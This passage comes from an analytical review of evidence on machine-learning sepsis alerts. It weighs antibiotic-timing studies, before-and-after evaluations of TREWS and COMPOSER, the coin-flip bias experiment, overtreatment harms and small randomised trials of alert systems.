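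A European trial produced different results in randomised and observational comparisons. Its emergency departments switched at randomly assigned times to completing a set of sepsis treatments within one hour. Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, report that average time to antibiotics fell from 113 to 40 minutes under the new policy, with no reduction in deaths. When researchers later compared the same patients by when they actually received antibiotics, those treated after the first hour had about twice the risk of death, according to EMJ's *Delays in Sepsis Antibiotics Double Mortality Risk*.

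Confounding would produce this gap. But the trial had only 872 patients. If the 4% rise in odds were causal and the death rate were as high as New York's, saving 73 minutes would lower the death rate by about 0.9 percentage points, far too little for a trial of that size to detect. An earlier randomised trial, in which ambulance crews gave antibiotics before patients reached hospital, also found no significant reduction in deaths (described in Schinkel, Paranjape and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Understanding the Effective Use of Antibiotics for Sepsis*). Together the trials make a large average benefit unlikely, but a small one, or a larger one in the sickest patients, is still possible.

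### Antibiotic timing in groups sorted by software

If faster treatment helps some patients more than others, a model might identify those who need antibiotics immediately. Gross and colleagues tested this on records of 34,087 emergency patients with suspected sepsis at two Californian health systems. When sepsis was suspected, the COMPOSER model classed it as probable or possible, and a second model, Shock-Net, estimated whether the patient would go into shock. The study excluded patients already in shock. The table covers the larger system, San Diego, and counts discharge to a hospice as a death. It omits a group of only 124 patients with possible sepsis and likely shock.

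| | Sepsis probable, shock likely | Sepsis probable, shock unlikely | Sepsis possible, shock unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,645 | 14,761 | 11,235 |
| Confirmed sepsis | 73.6% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Deaths | 23.2% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| Odds of death if antibiotics came after 1 hour | 29% higher (7% to 56% higher) | 39% higher (9% to 77% higher) | 115% higher (21% lower to 484% higher) |
| Odds of death if antibiotics came after 3 hours | 1% higher (16% lower to 22% higher) | 10% higher (5% lower to 28% higher) | 3% higher (25% lower to 41% higher) |

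Gross and colleagues conclude that patients with probable sepsis do better if they receive antibiotics within an hour, and that those with possible sepsis and a low risk of shock can wait. In the highest-risk group, 20.4% of patients treated within an hour died, compared with 24.7% of those treated between one and three hours and 23.4% of those treated later. If every hour of delay did harm, the last figure should be the highest. Patients treated within an hour may simply have had more obvious infections. At the second site, Irvine, the differences at one hour could have been due to chance.

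The conclusion about low-risk patients is also less certain than it sounds. Only 396 of them received antibiotics within an hour, and four of those died, so the one-hour comparison can't rule out a large harm from waiting. The three-hour comparison is more reassuring because it is based on many more deaths.

### How many deaths better care could prevent

An alert can prevent only deaths that better hospital care could have prevented. For *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality* (Rhee, Jones and colleagues, 2019), clinicians reviewed the records of 568 patients who died in six US hospitals or were discharged from them to hospice. Of these, 300 had sepsis. The reviewers judged 11 of the 300 deaths (3.7%) definitely or moderately likely to be preventable, and another 25 (8.3%) possibly preventable. Many of these patients had been dying of something else,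 and 40% already met the criteria for hospice care on admission, most often because of cancer.

Some of the 36 potentially preventable deaths were the kind an alert is meant to prevent. One elderly patient in fairly good health developed a fever on the fourth day in hospital and then became confused, but nobody started antibiotics until bacteria grew in the blood cultures. Late recognition played a part in only nine of the 36 deaths, however. In seven others, staff recognised the infection but were slow to give antibiotics. The remaining errors included the wrong antibiotic, late surgery or drainage, and bleeding after a procedure, none of which a sepsis alert would normally correct.

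If 150 of 1,000 patients with sepsis die, these estimates imply that ideal hospital care would have prevented at most 18 of the deaths, and an alert that eliminated every late recognition would have prevented four or five. A simulation by Donnelly, Seelye and colleagues (2024) produced a similar figure. Halving the time to antibiotics lowered 30-day mortality in sepsis by about 0.4 percentage points, or four deaths per 1,000 patients, according to a summary by the diagnostics company bioMérieux, *Accelerated Antibiotic Administration for Sepsis*.

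The 12% figure is only a rough upper limit. Reviewers often disagreed about which deaths were preventable. Reluctance to criticise colleagues at their own hospitals may have led them to rate too few deaths as preventable, although hindsight could have had the opposite effect. *Patient characteristics in sepsis-related deaths* cites a commentary by Laura Evans, which notes that the six hospitals followed sepsis guidelines much more closely than most. Hospitals that treat sepsis more slowly may have more preventable deaths. Even so, the 18% lower chance of death that Bayesian Health advertises would exceed what these reviewers thought possible from all improvements in hospital care combined.

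### What overtreatment costs

Programmes that speed up sepsis treatment also lead to treatment for patients who don't have sepsis. Todd and colleagues note that up to 30% of patients whom emergency staff initially treat for sepsis leave hospital without a diagnosis of infection. In Gross and colleagues' lowest-risk group in San Diego, 76% of patients received antibiotics, though only 15% had sepsis. Some of the patients without sepsis had infections that needed treatment, so the difference between those percentages overstates how many received antibiotics unnecessarily.

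Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, damage the liver or kidneys, and disturb the gut bacteria, which allows *Clostridioides difficile* to cause severe diarrhoea. In Donnelly and colleagues' data on about 1.56 million hospital stays, 12.8% of patients had an event that antibiotics might have caused. Liver injury affected 5.6%, a newly detected drug-resistant organism 3.5% and *C. difficile* infection 1.7%. Illness itself causes some of these events, so the percentages are not rates of harm from antibiotics. Kidney injury from unnecessary antibiotics, like fluid overload, can also make a false alarm look like a correct prediction.

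Donnelly and colleagues used a simulation to weigh these harms against the benefit of speed. The balance depended on "spillover", meaning how many patients without infection received antibiotics when a hospital sped up sepsis care. For each sepsis death averted, between one and 180 additional patients received antibiotics, and between zero and seven had an adverse event. Many people would accept even seven such events to save a life. However, the simulation did not count deaths from antibiotic resistance in future patients, and it assumed that earlier antibiotics are beneficial.

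Antibiotic resistance is the hardest harm to attribute to any one programme. Ford, Nemati and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Precision Sepsis Risk Stratification Into Systems-Based Antimicrobial Stewardship*, cite estimates that it contributes to nearly five million deaths a year worldwide. They argue that sepsis deadlines have added to it, but don't estimate by how much. The evidence that deadlines change prescribing is more direct. *Sepsis*, an article on standardised sepsis care, reports that an English payment scheme that rewarded giving antibiotics within an hour of diagnosis markedly increased their use in emergency departments, including the use of powerful drugs that the same scheme was meant to restrict.

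Seymour and colleagues warn that giving large volumes of fluid rapidly can flood the lungs and prolong the need for organ support. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's standard initial volume is about two litres. NICE, the British guideline body, is more cautious. *Evaluating and managing risk of severe illness or death* (2025) advises giving 250 millilitres at a time, reassessing the patient after each dose, and seeking senior advice if the patient has not improved enough after one litre.

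Staff time is limited too. The article on standardised care cites a review that found SEP-1, the US quality measure, could require up to 141 tasks and three hours of documentation for one patient. If other patients wait longer as a result, the delay will not appear in a study that follows only patients with sepsis.

### Using risk scores to hold back antibiotics

Ford and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Californian study, propose using the same models to reduce unnecessary treatment. A high score would prompt immediate antibiotics. For low-risk patients, the software would document the reasons for watchful waiting, and clinicians would receive feedback on their prescribing. They also want SEP-1 to allow more time for low-risk patients. This change would matter to hospitals because SEP-1 is now part of a federal programme that withholds 2% of their inpatient Medicare payments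 and redistributes the money according to performance.

Using a low score to justify waiting to treat reverses the usual role of an alert and makes missed cases more dangerous. Among the 11,235 San Diego patients in the lowest-risk group, 1,654 had sepsis and 182 went into shock. A low score that reassured staff could delay treatment for those patients, so staff would have to keep checking patients while they waited. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the models can be biased and that treatment can distort their later predictions, and they call for prospective studies.

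Clinicians may also treat quickly even when an assessment indicates that they can wait. In Todd and colleagues' trial, adding the procalcitonin result moved 58% of the patients whom NEWS2 had classed as high risk into a lower category, but antibiotic use within three hours did not fall.

### Treating at once or investigating first

Supporters of treating every flagged patient immediately can point out that nobody knows in advance who will deteriorate. The Hospitalist's *Does the time to first antibiotics affect the risk of progression* reports that 7.4% of more than 74,000 emergency patients with suspected sepsis at the University of Kansas Hospital went into septic shock. Each hour's delay in antibiotics raised that risk by 4%, according to Relias Media's *Delaying Antibiotics in Patients with Suspected Infection Increases Risk of Septic Shock*. A planned delay before treatment can also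 run longer than intended on a busy shift, and a doctor can stop antibiotics the next day if tests rule out infection.

The argument for investigating briefly before giving antibiotics is that many patients appear to lose little by waiting. Physician's Weekly's *Navigating the Impact of New SSC on Antibiotic Administration* describes a study of 166,559 emergency patients with suspected severe infection. For about 30% of them, guidelines allow three hours to give antibiotics. This group waited a median of 5.5 hours, and 2% died. Faster treatment could have prevented few deaths in this group because few patients died, though the wait may still have done harm. During the wait, a scan or blood test may show that the patient has heart failure or a clot in the lung, which need different treatment.

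Hallie Prescott, lead author of the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline, says in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* that "the faster you can diagnose sepsis and initiate treatment, the better patients do". But the guideline still allows up to three hours to start treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain and the patient is not in shock.

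When an alert fires, the evidence favours investigating before treating, unless the patient is in shock or clearly has a serious infection. The timing studies covered patients whom clinicians already suspected of infection. Alerts also flag patients whom nobody suspects, and most flagged patients do not have sepsis. Even the strongest findings on delay therefore do not justify treating every flagged patient before someone has examined them.

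## What non-randomised studies of live systems show

Much of the evidence that machine-learning sepsis alerts save lives comes from two studies, one of TREWS at five Johns Hopkins hospitals and the other of COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. Each reported that in-hospital mortality was nearly a fifth lower. Neither study randomly assigned patients to have an alert, so the results depend on how well the comparison patients represent what would have happened without it.

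### Prompt and late responses to TREWS

Roy Adams and colleagues published the TREWS outcome study in Nature Medicine in 2022. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the team analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of these patients. For the other 2,657, they dismissed it, confirmed it later or never replied. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (margin of error 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. This implies death rates of roughly 14% in the first group and 18% in the second.

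Every patient in both groups had an alert, so the study compares a prompt response with a late or absent one. It gives little evidence of what would have happened if the hospitals had never installed TREWS. Suppose 1,000 flagged patients have sepsis and the alert has no effect on who dies. In 600 the infection is obvious and 14% die. In the other 400 the signs are unclear and 18% die. If doctors confirm the alert promptly only for the obvious cases, the death rate will be four percentage points lower after prompt confirmation, even though the same 156 patients would have died without the alert.

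Something like this probably happened to some extent, since clinicians more often dismissed TREWS alerts for sicker patients and for those without the typical signs. The team adjusted for vital signs, laboratory results, severity, age and other illnesses, which should remove part of the bias, but it could not adjust for what doctors saw at the bedside and did not record. Some differences could also have biased the results against TREWS. For example, raised lactate, which makes sepsis easier to recognise but also predicts death, was more common among patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed (75% against 61%).

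The three-hour window creates a separate problem. Patients who die within three hours of the alert, before anyone has responded, all count in the late group, which raises its death rate. This bias is probably small. To explain the whole gap, about 90 of the 2,657 patients would have had to die within three hours, and the analysis excluded anyone who died before receiving an antibiotic. A more serious problem is that a doctor can give antibiotics 20 minutes after the alert and confirm the alert in the record two hours later. That patient counts as promptly confirmed, even though the treatment came before the confirmation that is supposed to have hastened it.

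The size of the effect is also hard to explain by faster antibiotics alone. Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly had antibiotics ordered 1.85 hours sooner. At the New York rate of 4% higher odds of death per hour of delay, that would account for about one of the 3.3 percentage points. Prompt confirmation might help in other ways, such as by bringing fluids or a senior doctor sooner, but part of the remainder probably reflects differences between the patients.

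### The coin-flip experiment

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, set out to show that this kind of comparison can produce a fall in deaths from nothing. They took past emergency records from San Diego and from Grady Hospital in Atlanta, and replaced the sepsis model with chance:

1. Starting at triage, they flipped a simulated coin repeatedly for each patient. The first head set off an imaginary alert.
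2. If the patient already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L at that moment, they assigned the patient to the "prompt" group with a probability of 60%.
3. Everyone else went into the "late" group, including all patients without a lactate result.
4. Like the TREWS team, they kept only patients with sepsis whose first antibiotic came within 24 hours after the alert.

| | San Diego, "prompt" | San Diego, "late" | Grady, "prompt" | Grady, "late" |
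|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 658 | 2,745 | 1,614 | 5,942 |
| Median time to antibiotics | 2.2 hours | 4.6 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Deaths in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

No clinician saw these alerts, so they cannot have prevented any deaths. Yet after adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, lactate level and severity, the odds of death in the late group were 2.2 times as high in San Diego and 1.6 times as high at Grady. The gap disappeared only when Nemati and colleagues also adjusted for whether a lactate result existed. Clinicians were already looking for sepsis in patients who had a result, and that attention explained the better outcome.

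They argue that TREWS was especially open to this bias because its alerts came late. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the version in use at one of the hospitals waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, at clinicians' request. By then staff may well have started their own investigation.

Three members of the TREWS team replied. Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, object that real clinicians would ignore an alert that went off at random, and would certainly not confirm it in step with lactate results. They then checked how often clinicians had placed relevant orders in the 24 hours before the real alerts:

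| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

The suspicion that Nemati and colleagues had predicted was present but much weaker than in their experiment, where every patient in the prompt group had a lactate result before the alert. When Adams and colleagues added these orders, the time of day, and the number of recent admissions and alerts to the main analysis, the difference in deaths shrank from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points (margin of error 1.1 to 4.5).

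Their figures also make it less likely that busy wards explain the result. If overstretched staff both answered late and gave worse care, late responses should have been more common when admissions were high. But admissions were slightly further above normal when staff confirmed promptly, though the differences were small. Late responses were a little more common at night.

The reply shows that the coin-flip experiment exaggerated the bias, but some bias remains. An order is a crude measure of suspicion, and a doctor who orders cultures only to rule sepsis out is less likely to confirm the alert and treat at once. Adjusting for these measures removed about a sixth of the effect, and a better measure might remove more.

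The timing of blood culture orders raises a further doubt about early warning. For 2,958 of the 4,220 promptly confirmed patients, someone had ordered a culture before TREWS raised its alert. Comparing the 1,262 promptly confirmed patients who had no earlier order with the 1,291 such patients in the other group would come closer to testing whether an alert helps when nobody has begun to look for infection.

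Both sides had something to gain. Suchi Saria, one of the three who replied, is affiliated with Bayesian Health. Four of the five critics also worked on the COMPOSER study, and two of them had founded a company, Healcisio. These interests don't show which side is right, and both teams published enough detail for others to check the argument.

### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

The COMPOSER study avoids the main weakness of the TREWS comparison because it included every emergency patient who met the sepsis criteria within 12 hours, whether or not a nurse answered an alert. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients treated between January 2021 and 6 December 2022 with 1,152 treated in the five months after the alert went live. They excluded patients who had moved to comfort care before sepsis began.

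| | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|
| Before the alert | 10.3% |
| Forecast for the five months, had there been no alert | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) |
| Actual figure for the five months | 9.5% |

The published effect, a fall of 1.9 percentage points or 17%, is the difference between the last two rows (margin of error 0.3 to 3.5 points) and corresponds to 22 deaths. The death rate itself fell by only 0.8 points. A plain comparison of the two percentages gives that change a margin of error from a 2.7-point fall to a 1.1-point rise, so it could easily be due to chance. More than half of the published effect comes from a forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen.

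The forecast came from a Bayesian structural time-series model, a method that Google researchers developed and that companies use to judge advertising campaigns. The model used data from the months before launch to estimate how the death rate drifted over time and how it varied with the season, the number of emergency visits, the hospital site, and patients' age, sex, severity, other illnesses and COVID-19 status. It then projected the death rate after launch using the actual values of those factors in that period. The estimated effect is the difference between the projected and actual death rates.

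Forecasting made sense because patients with sepsis do worse in winter and the alert went live in December, so simply comparing the two periods would have made the alert look worse than it was. But the team used monthly figures, which left about 23 data points for estimating a trend, a seasonal pattern and seven other relationships. The data covered only two earlier winters, one of them incomplete, and the pandemic disrupted both. Adjusting for each patient's COVID-19 status does not account for crowded intensive care units or exhausted staff. If the third winter was easier in those respects, the forecast was too high and the team wrongly attributed the difference to the alert.

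The result is also fragile, because the actual death rate of 9.49% lies just below the forecast's lower limit of 9.79%. About four more deaths among the 1,152 patients would have brought the rate inside the forecast range.

Changes in who counted as a case could also have lowered the death rate. The two groups were similar in age, other illnesses, lactate and SOFA score, and in the shares who needed ventilators or drugs to support blood pressure. However, the number of patients with sepsis rose from about 7.2 a day before launch to 7.9 afterwards, or about 110 extra patients in five months. If these were all mild cases who survived, the death rate without them would have been about 10.5%, slightly higher than before launch. The denominator effect described earlier is only a possibility here. Sepsis may be more common in winter, which could also explain the rise, and the team required at least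 four days of intravenous antibiotics, so a single precautionary dose could not create a case.

The changes in treatment look too small to have saved 22 lives:

- Timely antibiotics reached 84.6% of patients, against a forecast of 82.8%. That is about 20 extra patients.
- The full set of sepsis treatments reached 53.4%, against 48.4%, or just under 60 extra patients.

These changes could account for the whole effect only if full treatment saved the lives of more than a third of the patients who newly received it. Some patients may have benefited from faster treatment within the three-hour limit, which these measures cannot detect. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the alert may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. Organ dysfunction worsened slightly less over 72 hours, by 0.15 of a SOFA point, but transfers to intensive care did not clearly change.

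Staff completed the treatments more often at both hospitals, but deaths fell significantly at only one, a "safety net" hospital that treats many patients with poor access to care. The other was a specialised referral centre. The safety net hospital may have had more room to improve, but the difference could also be due to chance or to something else that changed at one site.

Even a real fall in deaths would not show that the model caused it. In the six months before launch, the team surveyed and trained nurses while physicians reviewed the model's output in silent mode. Staff then received regular feedback. Boussina and colleagues report that no other improvement programme was running, but they had no comparison department without the alert, and they accept that the study cannot establish cause. Five months is also too short to distinguish a lasting effect from the effect of the attention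 that any new system attracts. The study also did not measure harm to patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, rated the analysis in both the TREWS study and Boussina and colleagues' work at high risk of bias. They used a checklist for studies of predictive accuracy, which is only loosely suited to questions of cause and effect, but the weaknesses described above also suggest a high risk of bias.

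### Intensive care stays and costs in Mallorca

A longer before-and-after study, *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, August 2026), examined BIAlert-Sepsis, a machine-learning system at Son Llàtzer hospital in Palma. It compared a period when the hospital used a rule-based alert (2011 to March 2019) with a later period when it used BIAlert-Sepsis (April 2019 to June 2024, excluding the pandemic months).

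| | Rule-based alert | BIAlert-Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 6,168 | 1,871 |
| Admitted to intensive care | 34.4% | 30.4% |
| Average intensive care stay | 12.2 days | 11.85 days |
| Average ward stay | 15.4 days | 14.8 days |
| Average cost per patient | €26,517 | €24,630 |

Added sepsis labels are less of a concern at this hospital than in San Diego, because clinicians confirm each case as it occurs and sepsis made up 3.5% of admissions in both periods. Patients' age and severity were also similar.

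The estimated saving depends heavily on the assumed cost trend. The average cost fell by 7%, but the team's main statistical model attributes a 26% reduction to the system because it estimates that costs would otherwise have risen by 4.7% a year. The team also ran an interrupted time series analysis, which compares the level and slope of quarterly costs before and after the change. They found that costs had already been falling by €129 a quarter before the new system arrived. Because the two analyses imply opposite underlying trends, the 26% figure deserves little weight.

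In the interrupted time series, the cost per admission dropped by about €1,550 when the system went live, though the margin of error just includes no change, and the trend did not clearly change. After the pandemic, costs fell by roughly €2,000 a quarter, a rate that would bring the cost of an admission to zero within three or four years. The hospital's return to normal after COVID-19 is a more plausible explanation for such a steep decline than software that staff had been using since 2019. Giglio and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two effects. They also project a 528% return on the hospital's investment over five years, but this assumes that the system caused the savings.

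The team calculated costs by multiplying the days in each type of bed by a fixed daily price, so the cost results add little information beyond the lengths of stay. Fewer admissions to intensive care could mean that patients were less ill or had more trouble getting a bed. The team argues that patients were less ill, because readmissions did not rise and a separate analysis found no increase in deaths at the hospital. This study did not compare deaths or time to antibiotics.

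### Why pooling the studies does not settle it

Other before-and-after studies have reported much larger effects. Giglio and colleagues cite one by Burdick and colleagues in which hospital deaths among sepsis-related admissions fell by 39.5% after a machine-learning alert went live. That is more than three times the 12% of sepsis deaths that reviewers at six US hospitals thought even possibly preventable. Either care before the alert was far worse in the hospitals Burdick and colleagues studied, or the mix of patients whom staff labelled as septic changed.

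Reviews that combine such studies disagree on whether alerts reduce deaths. *Digital Alerting and Outcomes in Patients With Sepsis* pooled non-randomised studies and found hospital stays 1.3 days shorter with alerts, but no significant difference in deaths or in time to antibiotics. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* found improvements in some treatment measures, but none of the high-quality studies showed a difference in deaths. The effects of the alerts were also hard to separate from those of the response teams and standard order sets that hospitals introduced with them. The 2024 meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found fewer deaths with alerts, but no clear change in admissions to intensive care.

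The pooled risk ratio of 0.81 has a narrow margin of error (0.71 to 0.91), but that margin reflects the number of patients and does not account for bias. If most of the pooled studies compare a later period with an earlier one, and sepsis care or labelling was changing anyway, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise without removing the effect of those changes. Eleven of the 18 studies that reported deaths counted only those in hospital, so a hospital that starts moving dying patients to hospices sooner will look better on that measure. Studies with disappointing results may also be less likely to be published, which would push the pooled ratio further below 1.

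### Stronger comparisons without randomisation

A before-and-after study improves a great deal if it includes hospitals that did not change. Suppose deaths fall from 15% to 13% at hospitals that launch an alert, and from 15% to 14% over the same months at similar hospitals that do not. The second group shows what the season, the pandemic and general improvements in care did, so the estimated effect is one percentage point instead of two. Researchers call this difference-in-differences:

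effect = (change with the alert) − (change without it)

A difference-in-differences comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the alert. Researchers can check whether they did so in the years before launch, but can't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel. Where no single hospital is a good match, researchers can use a weighted mixture of several as a "synthetic control". In San Diego, comparison hospitals would have gone through the same winter, so their results would have directly tested the forecast of 11.4%. Giglio and colleagues considered both methods but found no suitable hospital that had comparable cost data and did not use a machine-learning alert.

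Control hospitals do not solve the labelling problem, because alerts can increase sepsis diagnoses at the hospitals that use them and not at the controls. Researchers can avoid this problem by selecting patients on their scores instead of their diagnoses. They can run the model on old records, or in silent mode at the comparison hospitals, to find the patients it would have flagged. They then compare deaths among all flagged patients, whatever their later diagnosis, so an extra blood culture cannot change who is in the study. Because most flagged patients do not have sepsis, the effect is diluted and the study needs many more patients.

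Threshold comparisons, the regression discontinuity method described earlier, do not need a second hospital. They also avoid the flaw in the TREWS study, because a patient just above the threshold counts in the alert group whether staff respond in five minutes or never. Repeated scoring complicates these comparisons, because a patient who scores 34 against a threshold of 35 may score 36 an hour later and trigger an alert. Treatment can also keep down the later scores of patients who had an alert, so a patient's highest score partly reflects what staff did. Classifying patients by their first score close to the threshold is safer. The comparison then measures the effect of an immediate alert relative to a later one or none.

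Such studies would need at least 6,700 patients on each side of the threshold, all with scores close to it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%. A single hospital would take years to see that many such patients, but a large health system that used the same threshold in all its hospitals might not.

Another approach is to emulate a trial. Researchers describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, specifying who could enter, when follow-up starts and which policies it compares, and then reproduce it as closely as they can from records. For TREWS, follow-up would start at the alert, and only patients without a culture order or antibiotics would enter. The analysis would put a copy of each patient's record in each of two groups, "confirm within three hours" and "do not confirm within three hours", and remove a copy once the clinicians' actions no longer matched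 its group. It would then give more weight to the remaining patients who resembled those removed. A patient who died an hour after the alert, before any clinician had responded to it, would count as a death in both groups, which would remove the bias caused by the three-hour window.

Emulating a trial corrects timing errors and makes the comparison explicit. It cannot account for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion of sepsis, which was the main objection to the TREWS result. The result could also depend on which factors researchers adjust for, as it did in the study by Pak and colleagues. A trial that compared alerts with no alerts would depend less on clinicians' choices, because the hospital decides when to switch the system on.

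Such a study could use Epic's customers. Dozens of health systems have moved from version 1 to version 2, and if they switched on different dates, those still using version 1 could serve as controls. Researchers could score patients with version 2 at every hospital and track deaths for 30 days, including deaths after discharge. This would estimate the benefit of version 2 over version 1. To estimate the benefit of either version over ordinary care, researchers would also need hospitals with no sepsis alert.

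## What randomised trials show

The doubts about the TREWS and COMPOSER results concern how patients came to be in each group. In a randomised trial, chance determines who has the alert, so it is more likely that the alert caused any difference in outcomes. Few trials of machine-learning sepsis alerts have reported results, and most of those were too small to detect a realistic change in deaths. SCREEN, a much larger trial, tested a simple rule rather than a machine-learning model.

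### Four trials of machine-learning alerts

In the table, the figure for the alert group comes first.

| Trial | What the trial randomised | Control group | Patients analysed | Primary outcome | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco intensive care, 2016–17 | Patients | Existing rule-based alert | 142 | Hospital stay: 10.3 v 13.0 days | 9.0% v 21.3% |
| Cleveland emergency department, 2019 | Patients | Silenced alerts | 598 | Time to antibiotics: 2.3 v 3.0 hours; days alive and out of hospital: 24.1 v 22.5 | No significant difference |
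| Thai emergency department, published 2024 | Staff shifts | Rule-based alert | 574 | Antibiotics within one hour: 68.4% v 60.1% | No benefit reported |
| Four children's emergency departments, 2022–23 | Date each department started | No visible alert | 1,331 | Antibiotics and fluids within one hour: 39.0% v 38.9% | Trial measured shock: no difference |

Several of these results come with a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the alert had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

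### Intensive care patients in San Francisco

The earliest of the four trials ran for three months in two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. Every patient had the hospital's existing rule-based sepsis alert. For about half of them, chosen at random, a model from the company Dascena also calculated a risk score each hour, mainly from vital signs and age. If the score passed 80 out of 100, the charge nurse received a phone call and assessed the patient in the usual way.

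Six of the 67 patients in the model group died in hospital, compared with 16 of the 75 in the control group, a difference of 12.4 percentage points (confidence interval about 1 to 24 points). Patients in the model group also received antibiotics 2.8 hours sooner on average.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest. The team used one-tailed tests, which check for a change in only one direction and so halve the p-value. The published p-value for length of stay, the primary outcome, was 0.042. An ordinary two-tailed test would give 0.084, which is not significant. The difference in deaths would also have been non-significant on a two-tailed test if one more patient in the model group had died.

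Half of the difference in deaths came from patients without a sepsis diagnosis, of whom three of 45 died with the model and eight of 55 without it. The alert might have prevented sepsis in some of them, but a more likely explanation is that chance put sicker patients in the control group. The published comparison of the groups covers age, sex, ethnicity and diagnoses, but includes no score for how ill the patients were.

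Dascena's involvement is another reason for caution. Two of its employees carried out the statistical analysis, and the other three authors had received consulting fees or research grants from the company.

### Epic's model and a pharmacist in Cleveland

Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis*, tested a sepsis alert at MetroHealth's main emergency department in Cleveland. Emergency staff saw a flag in the patient's record, and a pharmacist received a message. According to Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Sepsis notification system monitored by pharmacists improves patient outcomes*, the pharmacist then ordered blood tests, antibiotics and fluids where appropriate.

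The model tested in 2019 was version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the software silenced alerts for the control group but recorded when they would have appeared.

Patients with the alert received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for those without it (p = 0.039). Overall use of antibiotics and fluids did not differ between the groups, so there was no sign that the alert led to overtreatment.

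The trial's main measure of patient benefit was the number of days, out of the first 28, that a patient spent alive and out of hospital. The median was 24.1 days with the alert and 22.5 without it (p = 0.011). This measure can improve because fewer patients die, because patients go home sooner, or both. Neither death in hospital nor length of stay differed significantly by itself (p = 0.086 and p = 0.124 respectively, as reported in Hospital Pharmacy Europe).

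This is the best randomised evidence so far that a machine-learning sepsis alert helps patients. But faster antibiotics probably explain little of the gain. If each hour of delay raises the odds of death by 4%, as in the New York data, saving 42 minutes would lower the death rate by about half a percentage point. The pharmacist may have helped in other ways, or the result may be partly due to chance, since it comes from one department over five months.

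Version 1 is also the model that performed no better than chance at Michigan once researchers removed scores generated after clinicians had begun to act. Yasir Tarabichi told Contagion that such validation studies measure how well the model performs, whereas the trial's question was "Can a physician do better with the presence of a model?" The two findings are compatible because a pharmacist who receives a message can speed up treatment even if the doctor already suspects sepsis. In that case, much of the benefit might come from the pharmacist, and a message triggered by a simple vital-signs rule might work as well. The trial had no group that used such a rule, so it cannot separate the model's effect from the pharmacist's.

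### Alternating alerts by shift in Thailand

A trial by Kijpaisalratana and colleagues in the emergency department of a Thai referral hospital compared alerts from a machine-learning model, shown on a shared screen during some shifts, with a conventional rule-based alert used on the other shifts. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, report results for 256 patients with sepsis on the machine-learning shifts and 318 on the rule-based shifts.

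The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour of triage was 8.3 percentage points higher with the model (p = 0.04), but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Both can be true because the medians were close to the one-hour limit, where slightly faster treatment moves many patients from late to on time. A four-minute difference is very unlikely to affect survival.

Randomising shifts means staff don't have to handle two systems at once, but it makes the analysis harder. Patients on the same shift share doctors and crowding, so they provide less information than the same number of patients randomised individually. A simple comparison of the two percentages that ignores shifts gives a p-value of 0.04, the same as the published one. If the published test also ignored shifts, the true uncertainty is greater and the result might not be significant.

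Taj and colleagues had some concerns about bias in the trial. Staff knew which alert was running when they identified patients, and the two groups were quite different in size. Al-Juhani and colleagues rated the same trial at low risk of bias, but they used their checklist for prediction models, which does not cover how a trial allocates patients.

Taj and colleagues list four studies that found fewer deaths, and neither this trial nor the Cleveland one is among them. Trials of this size could hardly have shown a reduction in deaths. If 15% of 574 patients died, there would be about 86 deaths, and reducing deaths in one group by a tenth would prevent about four.

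### Children's emergency departments

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial in which four children's emergency departments switched on an alert at different times, in random order. Two models screened for children who were not yet in shock but at high risk of it, one on arrival and the other two hours later. Staff saw few alerts and told interviewers that the system was useful and unobtrusive. The departments were still using it six months after the trial.

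The alert made no measurable difference to care. The primary outcome was whether children received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of sepsis being suspected. About 39% did in both groups, and the adjusted odds were 7% higher with the alert, with a margin of error from 39% lower to 88% higher. There was also no clear difference in shock or time to antibiotics.

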